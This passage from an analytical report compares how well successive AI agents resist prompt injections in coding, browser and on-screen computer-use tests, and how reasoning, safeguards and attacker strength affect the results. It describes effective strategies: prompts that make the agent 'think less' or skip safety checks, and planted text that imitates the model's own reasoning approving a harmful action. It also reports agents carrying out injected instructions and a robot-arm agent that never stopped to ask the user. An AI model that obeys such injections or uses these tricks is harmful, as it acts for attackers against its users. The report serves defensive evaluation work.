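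With thinking on, Opus 4.8 resisted every attempt in more scenarios, but attacks succeeded more often in the rest. In scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded, about 14% of attempts worked with thinking on and 10% with it off. Reasoning may make the model settle more consistently on one reading of a situation, whether or not that reading is correct, though this is only a guess based on 14 scenarios.

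### Why might screens be different?

Labels on tool output may explain the gap between coding and computer use. While reasoning, a coding agent can refer back to the label that marks a file as tool output and consider whether it should follow instructions from a file. A screenshot has no such labels inside it, so a computer-use agent has to reason from layout and wording.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers another possible explanation. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked material resembles what the model saw in training, and when the model is already fairly robust. Robustness training could teach a model to follow a safety rule, which it then applies more reliably if it has time to reason. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios in their competition, which they built from real coding transcripts, may have looked more like safety-training data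 than their other scenarios. If developers have trained their models on fewer attacks in screenshots, reasoning would help less against those attacks.

The results for Sonnet 4.6 fit the part about familiarity better than the part about robustness. With thinking off, the model resisted the computer-use attacks much better than the coding attacks, but thinking helped far more against the coding attacks. But the two settings used different attacks, so the results may not show where the model was more robust.

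The gap could come from differences between the attackers rather than between text and images. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on older Claude models, and Anthropic then used it on newer ones. The computer-use attacker optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. If either attacker's attacks were developed mainly against one thinking mode, they would probably work best in that mode.

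Thinking could also have made the agents less willing to follow instructions on the screen but better at carrying them out, so that the two effects cancelled. If the effects were large, this would require a big improvement in skill. Injections against Opus 4.8 succeeded 1.15 times as often with thinking as without it. If thinking had halved the share of instructions that the model adopted, its combined success rate at the other stages would have had to rise by a factor of 2.3. That rate can't exceed 100%, so it would have been at most 43% without thinking. This seems too low for a strong agent, especially as Anthropic describes the scenarios in an earlier version of this test as simplified, with injections that the agent can always find. Smaller effects could still have cancelled.

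An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same attack in the same task, once as text and once in a screenshot, and running both with thinking on and off. The researcher would then calculate

relative effect = (image success, on ÷ off) / (text success, on ÷ off)

A value of 1 would mean that thinking changes the success rate by the same factor in both forms. A higher value would mean that thinking helps less with images. The published coding and computer-use rates for Opus 4.8 give a value of nearly 3, but this reflects differences in the tasks and attacks as well as the effect of images.

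### Claude Opus 4.6 and two older models

In the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on the model in the computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time with thinking and 20.0% without it. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded against each of the three models in the card, again without safeguards.

| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
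| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 18.3 | 41.8 | 20.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 31.6 | 19.0 | 16.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 0.3 | 28.0 | 6.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.7 | 35.4 | 5.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 0.0 | 17.8 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.49 |

Anthropic says extended thinking "further improves robustness" for Opus 4.6 in computer use, but its results support this only weakly. Without safeguards, the attacker's single-attempt success rate was 2.2 percentage points lower with thinking. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios with thinking and 85.7% without, a difference of one scenario if the test had 14, as it did in later system cards. With safeguards, the single-attempt rates were almost identical, at 9.7% with thinking and 10.0% without.

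For Sonnet 4.5, thinking reduced the attack rate in coding by about 40% but more than doubled it in computer use, from 19.0% to 41.8%. In the browser, both older models were somewhat easier to attack with thinking on.

On a test of agents that use software tools and read text, an attacker given 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic says that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust and that this reversal did not appear in its other injection tests of Opus 4.6. It couldn't investigate the cause because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's outputs. On the same benchmark, thinking later appeared to help Opus 4.8 (9.6% with thinking, 14.4% without) and to hurt Opus 4.7 very slightly (6.0% with, 4.8% without). So the benefit of thinking in coding doesn't reliably extend even to other text-based tests.

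### A browser test where thinking hurt

Among recent models, thinking increased susceptibility most in the browser test, where professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it. At least one of ten attempts worked in 81 of the 129 environments with thinking, compared with 60 without. A difference this large across so many environments is unlikely to be due to chance.

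The effect probably comes from how the model responds after seeing an injection, not from better navigation, because the score covers only injections that the model viewed. The model may be reading the injection more carefully, finding more reasons to obey it, or carrying it out more competently.

The attacks may also have happened to suit the way Opus 4.8 reasons. The red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, but thinking made almost no difference to that model, with rates of 40.0% and 41.1%. If the attacks were generally good at misleading models that reason, thinking should have made Opus 4.7 more susceptible too. Thinking didn't make Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 more susceptible either. The cause seems to be something specific to how Opus 4.8 reasons about web content.

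The browser supplies both screenshots and page text, so this result can't show whether the model reasoned badly about images. Safeguards removed nearly all of the difference. With them on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with thinking and in none without it.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If reasoning protects a model, attackers have a reason to shorten it. Zaremba and colleagues tested a "Think Less" attack, which combined a prompt designed to reduce reasoning with 64 examples of the model doing what the attacker wanted. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They point out that defenders can look for this attack by flagging suspiciously short reasoning.

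Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used a similar approach, telling the agent to stop thinking critically or to skip its safety checks. This strategy succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, the second-highest rate among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

The most successful strategy was to plant text that imitated a model's private reasoning, as though the agent had already considered the harmful action and approved it. It worked in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, compared with about 3.2% across the whole competition. Attempts used four strategies on average, so the success rate can't be attributed to the imitation alone. But it was among the most effective strategies against models from OpenAI and Anthropic and against open-weight models.

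Most models in the Arena had thinking switched off, so this result doesn't show whether thinking makes a model more vulnerable to imitation. Thinking might make a model easier to fool, because the model is used to acting on text of this kind, or harder to fool, because it writes its own reasoning after reading the planted text and can contradict what it read. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on a range of models, the imitations worked 27% of the time, compared with around 30% for the best strategies. They suggest that models may expect reasoning in different formats, so an imitation that works on one may fail on another.

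The Arena compared two versions of Kimi K2, one with thinking and one without, on 2,449 text-based attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version with thinking and 35% against the version without. The two versions may also have been trained differently, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of thinking.

The set of attacks was also slightly biased against the thinking version. Participants had developed some of the attacks against that version during the competition, while the other version was added only for the reruns. The true benefit of thinking could therefore be larger than five percentage points, at least for attacks in text.

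### More effort on a robot arm

Developers can also vary how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at three effort levels as a coding agent controlling a simulated robot arm. The 36 tasks included ordinary requests that were dangerous in the circumstances, openly malicious requests from the user, and injections by a third party. The injected text was in emails, software updates and output from the robot's software, not on a screen.

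Across all tasks, about 72% of runs ended in harm when the model reasoned least, 75% at the middle setting and 94% when it reasoned most. The injection cases contributed nothing to this rise, so it doesn't show that more reasoning makes agents easier to attack. The table gives the case counts implied by the published percentages.

| Type of task | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
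| Ordinary request, dangerous situation | 12 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| Malicious user | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Injection by a third party | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| All tasks | 26 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 33 of 35 |

One malicious-user case appears to be missing at high effort. With 11 injection cases, a single case changes the rate by 9 percentage points, so the dip at medium effort is little evidence of a real difference. A modest effect of effort on injections could easily go unnoticed, and an increase would be especially hard to see because the rate was already close to 100%.

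The overall rise seems to come from better execution. Sun and Zhang counted a run as a refusal if the agent declined the task or explained the risk and waited for confirmation, and they recorded no refusals at any effort level. Every run that didn't end in harm was therefore a failed attempt, for example because the agent handled the arm badly, and the agent made fewer such mistakes at high effort.

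The injections may have required less physical skill. In one, an email falsely claims that a joint of the arm can rotate only 40 degrees, and the attack succeeds as soon as the agent saves that limit in a settings file. A model that can already edit a file gains little from extra planning on such a task. More reasoning could still have helped GPT-6 Astra question the email, but it never stopped to ask the user in these runs.

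## How robustness changed across successive model releases

Comparing successive models from one company holds its general approach to training roughly constant. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a consistent effect of capability should appear as a trend. Anthropic has published results from nearly the same computer-use test for models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.1. The newest models are much harder to attack than the oldest, but the improvement was far from steady, and attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Claude Opus 4.8 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

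### Fourteen scenarios on a screen

The series uses the computer-use test in which Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. The table combines results from Anthropic's May, July and September 2026 system cards, all with thinking on. The last column shows the attack success rate with Anthropic's probes switched on. Probes are small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection.

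| Model | Card | Attempts that succeeded | Count out of 2,800 | Scenarios with any success | Success rate with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May | 12.0% | 336 | 6 | 6.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.46% | 13 | 1 | 0.61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May | 0.43% | 12 | 3 | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 7.14% | 200 | 7 | 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 0.82% | 23 | 4 | 0.46% |
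| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 2.25% | 63 | 4 | 1.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.54% | 15 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.18% | 5 | 1 | 0.18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 2.50% | 70 | 6 | 1.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.07% | 2 | 2 | 0.07% |

The May results are comparable with each other because Anthropic used the same attacker as for the Opus 4.7 release. In July and September, it kept the 14 scenarios and 200 attempts and reprinted results for some older models, but it didn't say whether the attacker had changed. If Shade learned mostly from older models, newer ones would look more robust in the table than they are, but that can't explain why Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7.

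Small differences in the table mean little. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan's earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Opus 5 thus had three runs with some form of thinking, in which 15, 11 and 5 attempts succeeded. Sonnet 5 had two, in which 63 and about 169 succeeded. Because results for the same model varied by up to threefold, a gap of that size between two models could come from the thinking setting or from chance, but a fifteenfold gap is much harder to explain that way.

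After the correction, thinking seems to protect Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against on-screen injections, although it did little for Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. With the right settings, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it. For Sonnet 5, the corrected rates are 2.25% and 4.86%. In the July figures for Opus 5, thinking had appeared to make no difference, with rates of 0.54% with it and 0.39% without.

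### Capability and attack success in the series

Attack success rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability across four Anthropic models, so capability alone does not determine susceptibility. Attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Opus 5, but 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8, which is neither the weakest nor the strongest of the four. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of its capability tests but weaker overall than Mythos Preview. It describes Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8, with some of its largest gains in computer use.

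These rankings are of general capability, and the models could rank differently on computer use. Anthropic measures computer use with OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, but it switched from OSWorld-Verified in May to OSWorld 2.0 in July, which makes it hard to track a single capability score across the series.

Attack success fell between successive models of the same class, from 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 2.25% for Sonnet 5, and from 2.50% for Fable 5 to 0.07% for Fable 5.1. Both new models were more capable than the ones they replaced, so greater capability doesn't have to make an agent easier to attack.

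### Was Opus 4.8 really less robust?

Attacks succeeded at least once in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8, compared with one against Opus 4.7. If the Opus 4.7 scenario was among the seven, six scenarios changed and all of them got worse. By chance, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The increase in successful attempts alone would not show that more scenarios were affected, because 200 successes could all come from the 200 attempts at a single scenario.

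Other kinds of tests mostly showed a change in the same direction. The table compares the two models with thinking on. The tool-use row gives the chance, as reported by Anthropic, that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. The other rows give the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
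| Computer use | 0.46 | 7.14 | 0.61 | 5.11 |
| Coding | 2.34 | 7.03 | 0.43 | 2.09 |
| Tool use, 100 attempts | 6.0 | 9.6 | not given | not given |
| Browser use | 40.0 | 31.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

In coding, Opus 4.8's regression from Opus 4.7 is clearer when attackers get one attempt than when they get 200. With 200 attempts, they succeeded at least once in 24 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.7 and in 23 against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the browser test, but professional red-teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably exaggerated its weakness.

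A one-week competition in which people attacked the models directly avoids that problem. Gray Swan hid the models' identities and offered prizes for successful attacks in 12 scenarios covering tool use, coding and browser use. Opus 4.8 was again less robust than Opus 4.7 and more robust than Sonnet 4.6. This supports a general decline in robustness from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't confirm the size of the decline for on-screen injections, because none of the scenarios tested computer use through a graphical interface.

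Anthropic concluded that its safeguards close the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in practice. The table supports this for the browser but not for computer use, where, even with safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about eight times as often as attacks on Opus 4.7. In coding, the ratio between the two models' attack success rates was larger with safeguards than without them.

Opus 4.8's greater skill at carrying out attacks is unlikely to explain the computer-use result. If Opus 4.7 had been just as likely to adopt injected instructions, it would have had to fail to reach, read or complete about 93% of the attacks that it would otherwise have carried out. That isn't plausible for an agent only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8. Attacks also rarely succeeded on Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 must therefore have been more likely than Opus 4.7 to adopt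 injected instructions, presumably because Anthropic had trained it differently.

### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic defended Opus 4.8 as "a better trade-off between robustness and false positives", where a false positive is harmless content that a model mistakes for an injection. It said this about the coding test with safeguards on, but also claimed that the model produces fewer false positives in general. False positives matter to users because an agent that rejects a site's legitimate instructions can't finish a booking.

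A lower false-alarm rate could mean either that a model has become more trusting or that it has become better at telling harmless instructions from planted ones. Signal detection theory, a standard account of judgment under uncertainty, separates these. Suppose the agent gives each instruction on the screen a suspicion score and rejects those above some threshold. If the scores of harmless and planted instructions follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

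discrimination = z(share of planted instructions rejected) − z(share of harmless instructions rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Treating every failed attack as a rejection, Opus 4.7 rejected 99.54% of planted instructions, giving a z of 2.60. Opus 4.8 rejected 92.86%, giving a z of 1.47. The false-alarm rates below are invented.

| Case | Planted instructions rejected | Harmless instructions rejected (invented) | Discrimination |
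|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 99.54% | 5% | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.8, if it only became more trusting | 92.86% | 0.3% | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.8, if false alarms did not fall | 92.86% | 5% | 3.1 |

If Opus 4.8 is less robust only because Anthropic chose a threshold that flags fewer instructions as injections, it can still distinguish injections from legitimate instructions as well as its predecessor. In that case, false alarms should also have fallen. If they didn't, Opus 4.8 is worse at telling the two apart. Anthropic's claim suggests something closer to a change of threshold, but it gave no false-alarm rate alongside its injection results, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms fell as robustness declined.

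Another test gives some support to the idea that Opus 4.8 became more trusting. Anthropic asked models to carry out plainly harmful computer tasks, such as unauthorized surveillance, and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% of them, compared with 89.29% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop largely to Opus 4.8 more readily starting tasks without considering their purpose. A model that scrutinizes users' requests less might also scrutinize adverts less. But Opus 4.8 refused more of the harmful requests that involved writing code than Opus 4.7 did, so it hadn't become more trusting in every setting.

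Any such trade-off wasn't permanent. Opus 5's attack success rate returned to about the level of Opus 4.7, while it completed 99.82% of permitted but sensitive coding tasks in Anthropic's tests, the same share as Opus 4.8. It evidently didn't become robust by refusing anything that looked suspicious. This is only indirect evidence about false alarms, because the tasks came from the user, not from on-screen text. A direct test would measure how often each model ignores harmless on-screen instructions that it needs to follow.

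### Browser agents from late 2025 to mid-2026

Anthropic's browser tests go back further, but it has replaced the attacks several times as models became more resistant to them. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted successes among the injections that each model encountered. The table shows the percentage of these injections that succeeded against each model without safeguards, with the safeguards then in use, and with improved safeguards.

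| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Sonnet 4.5 was no more robust than Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three 4.5 models, did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, though the difference could be chance. Only Opus 4.5 was clearly more robust, and even so, the worst model's attack success rate was less than twice the best model's. The improved safeguards made a larger difference, reducing each model's rate by a factor of five to seven compared with no safeguards.

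By May 2026, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in the automated browser test, so Anthropic replaced that test with the harder one, which has 129 environments and ten attempts in each. The next table shows results with thinking on, as percentages of attempts unless marked otherwise. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Model | No safeguards | Environments with any success | May safeguards | Auto mode |
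|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7 | 98 of 129 | 23.6 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0 | 101 of 129 | 4.2 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9 | 18 of 129 | 2.4 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | not given | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | not given | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | not given | 0 |

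In this evaluation, robustness fell sharply within the Mythos line. Attacks succeeded in 18 environments against Mythos Preview and in 71 against its successor, Mythos 5. Sonnet 5, from a less capable class, had by far the lowest rate. Better navigation can't explain these differences, because Anthropic chose the environments so that the models would always see the attack.

Opus 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, mainly because attacks worked in fewer environments. Attacks worked against Opus 4.8 in 81 environments, where about half of the attempts succeeded. They worked against Opus 5 in only 11, but about 43% of the attempts in those environments still succeeded. Opus 5 seems to resist most of these attacks completely and to remain quite vulnerable to a few. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist attacks by recognising familiar ones, which would fit this pattern, but a model with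 good judgment and a few blind spots would produce it too.

Anthropic kept the environments out of training, but later models may have learned from similar attacks. The improvement is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 resists the tricks that worked on Opus 4.7, but weaker evidence that it resists tricks nobody has tried on it yet.

Opus 5 with auto mode had a zero attack success rate across 129 scenarios, while the model alone resisted 96.3% of attempts. Zero out of 129 is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks working in about 2% of similar environments. Some press coverage gave the impression of a more complete solution, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which highlighted the zero success rate.

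### Safeguards help less on screens

Safeguards have protected browser agents far better than agents that operate a full graphical interface. For Opus 4.8 with thinking on, they cut the attack success rate by 98% in the browser test, from 31.5% to 0.5%, but by only 28% in the computer-use test. They cut Sonnet 5's rate in computer use by about a third. Probes reduced Opus 5's already low rate in July but made no difference in September, when only five attacks succeeded without them.

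Safeguards also gave limited protection against on-screen injections earlier in 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that after 200 attempts, an attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Its software can often inspect a browser page as text, whereas a screenshot mixes planted words with everything else on the display, which may make an injection harder to detect. Shade also optimised its computer-use attacks against the test cases, while the red-teamers used a fixed set of browser attacks. Whatever the reason, an agent working from screenshots currently has to rely more on its own judgment, so a regression like the one in Opus 4.8 matters more for it than for a browser agent.

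### When an older model takes over

Since September, a release's score can also reflect an older model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks or biology. When one is triggered, the software can pass the request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Anthropic included these handovers in its injection tests because users encounter them in practice.

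Attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in the browser test, which Anthropic had reduced to 110 environments. Anthropic reported how many successes involved each model, so readers can roughly calculate the rates.

| Model handling the session | Approximate attempts | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 throughout | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Handed over to Opus 4.8 | 121 | 20 | 17% |
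| Handed over to Opus 5 | 55 | 1 | 2% |

More than two thirds of the successful attacks worked on a model Anthropic had released in May. Fable 5.1, the new model, might have done worse on the sessions it gave up, since they could have contained harder attacks. Still, its overall attack success rate of 2.64% probably overstates its susceptibility.

The effect was even larger in coding. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard meant to stop people from using the model for hacking had made the product more vulnerable to injections by passing requests to a model that was less resistant to them.

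In the computer-use test, only 10% of requests to Fable 5.1 were handed over to Opus 4.8, and one attack succeeded against each model. Anthropic releases models of this class as two versions of one model with different safeguards. Handovers could also explain why attacks in that test succeeded more often against Fable 5 (2.50%) than against Mythos 5 (0.82%). If attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded at their usual rate of 7.14%, handing over about 27% of requests would account for the difference.

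In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 environments against Mythos 5 in July, but in only 18 of 110 against Fable 5 in September. Even if attacks on Mythos 5 had succeeded in all 19 environments that Anthropic removed, they would still have succeeded in 52 of the remaining 110. Handing requests to Opus 4.8 shouldn't have helped much either, because it was about as susceptible as Mythos 5 in this test. Some other change in the software or settings probably reduced the number of successful attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing browser scores from different months.

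### The latest Claude models

Claude Opus 5.5 followed Fable 5.1 later in September and improved further at computer use. Anthropic reports that it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Without production safeguards, it refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, so the apparent link between suspicion of users and resistance to injections doesn't always hold.

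Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick and repetitive work, in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use tests. Yet it is much less capable in other respects. In an evaluation of multi-stage cyber operations, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5.

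Haiku 5.5's resistance to on-screen injections is some of the best evidence in the series that robustness doesn't require frontier capability. However, the published comparison doesn't separate refusals from failures, so part of that resistance could come from Haiku failing to complete attacks. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

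### What other developers publish

Other companies have published much less that bears on screens. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of several developers in mid-2026 and found the following.

| Developer and models | Injection test in its safety documents | Covers screens or browsers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services | No |
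| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a benchmark of text-based agents | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser use | Yes |

None of these rivals' results can therefore be compared with Anthropic's series. A missing number isn't evidence that a model is weak, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, as The Decoder notes. But without comparable results over several releases, outsiders can't tell whether these companies' agents have become more or less susceptible.

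Gray Swan's benchmark provides some data on newer models. The expanded version that Anthropic published in September has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,804 attacks developed in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The most robust model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most other developers' models were between 24% and 53%.

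Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. That makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it doesn't isolate computer use. The overall scores also include coding and tool use, and Qwen 3.8 wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios. Anthropic did give separate rates for Fable 5.1, its most robust model on this benchmark, which was noticeably weaker in computer use (4.1%) than in coding (0.3%) or tool use (zero).

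Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the smaller version of this benchmark in July and 4.8% in September. The model hadn't changed, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks, and some requests now went to Opus 4.8. A new model's first score on an old set of attacks can evidently make it look more robust than it is.

### Checks from outside the company

Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its testing partner, Gray Swan. The full-length computer-use runs by Liao and colleagues are more independent but cover only older models. Opus 4.6 was more robust than Opus 4.5 both in those runs, where the attack success rate fell from 83% to 50%, and in Anthropic's test with thinking, where it fell from 28.0% to 17.8%. Each is a relative drop of roughly 40%.

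The two sources report opposite results for the release before that. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.5. In the runs by Liao and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.5, partly because Sonnet 4.5 stopped suddenly ten times. The agents in those runs also had to find the injection and then carry out a longer task, which gives a more skilled model more opportunity to do the attacker's work. A developer whose tests place every agent directly in front of the injection could therefore measure an improvement between releases even as users become less safe, because users' agents have to reach the injection themselves.

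The page-image test in *MemHarmBench*, an outside evaluation, found that injections had a positive effect in about half of the cases for Haiku 5.5, one of the newest models. Haiku 5.5 had largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. The two results are compatible because an injection can affect an agent with memory even if the agent doesn't complete the attack. They suggest that planted text can still influence a model that rarely carries out the attacker's whole task.

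## How results depend on the strength of the attacker

An attack success rate depends on both the agent and the attacker, although developers usually report it as a property of the agent. When the rate falls between two releases, the newer agent may be harder to fool, or the attacks may be out of date. A static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks, can't distinguish these explanations, because the developer may have trained the newer agent on the same or similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack. An adaptive test better shows how the agent would fare against a determined attacker, but only if the attacker in the test is skilled.

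### When the attacks get old

In early 2026, all 200 of Shade's attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, VentureBeat reported. By May, the standard version of Shade couldn't break Anthropic's latest models in coding, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Given 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, the retrained attacker succeeded at least once in 57.5% of the scenarios against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and in 95% with thinking off. Tested only against the old version, Opus 4.8 would probably have looked almost impossible to break.

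The retrained attacker is better suited to attacking some models than others. It trained against Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded against that model in 90% of scenarios. It had never trained against Claude Mythos Preview, and it succeeded in none of the scenarios when that model had thinking turned on. Mythos Preview also did well in other tests, so it may really be much more robust, but Opus 4.6 also had a perfect coding score before Anthropic looked for a stronger attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a Shade test of another model, warns that comparisons between models need caution because Shade trained against Claude. If anything, that training should make Claude look weaker than its rivals.

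Fixed benchmarks go out of date faster. Anthropic used to report results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, whose attacks came from an earlier public competition. It dropped the benchmark with Sonnet 5 because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that even the human-written attacks from the newer Indirect Prompt Injection Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

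A low success rate for old attacks may be a poor guide to the rate for new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In the automated versions, a program proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and bases the next round on the most successful texts. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, while this kind of search succeeded 96% of the time.

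Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps on newer models. *IterInject* started from the fixed attacks in InjecAgent and revised them using feedback from the agent. *Climbing the Hill* trained attacker models against progressively harder targets, then tested them on AgentDojo, which was not part of their training. All results in the table are for models that work from text.

| Study | Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive or trained attacker |
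|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| *IterInject* | Qwen3.5-27B, directly harmful actions | 0% | 69% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6 Luna, one try | 0% | 41.7% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6 Terra, one try | 0% | 10.4% |

For Qwen, using feedback to revise the benchmark's own prompts raised the attack success rate from zero to 18%. Better starting prompts raised it to 24% without revision and 67% with it.

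Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, so their results show that someone can break these defences, but not how often ordinary attackers will. Adaptive attackers can also be weak. Kurakin and colleagues tested Siren, which they describe as the only adaptive attacker that outsiders can freely reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models.

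The evidence from on-screen attacks is thinner but points the same way. *SIR* (2026) compared two automated attackers on the same computer-use agents, giving each ten runs per task. Its own attacker broke far more tasks than an earlier one called MUZZLE, and on the tasks that each eventually broke, it needed about half as many runs. *ConArtist* (2026) attacked agents on the forum pages from Liao and colleagues' benchmark and found that revising the attack over just three attempts raised the success rate. Both papers compare a new method with its rivals, so they may overstate the new method's advantage. Still, a tester who had used only MUZZLE would have judged these agents safer than they are.

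### Attacks that work on everyone else

Results also depend on which model an attack first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the Arena and reran them on all of the models. The table shows how often attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others.

| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
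| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score if it had been tested only with the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL. Its 2.5% attack success rate across the whole set also understates its vulnerability, because most of the attacks were developed on less robust models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found the same problem with automated attacks on text-based agents, where attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

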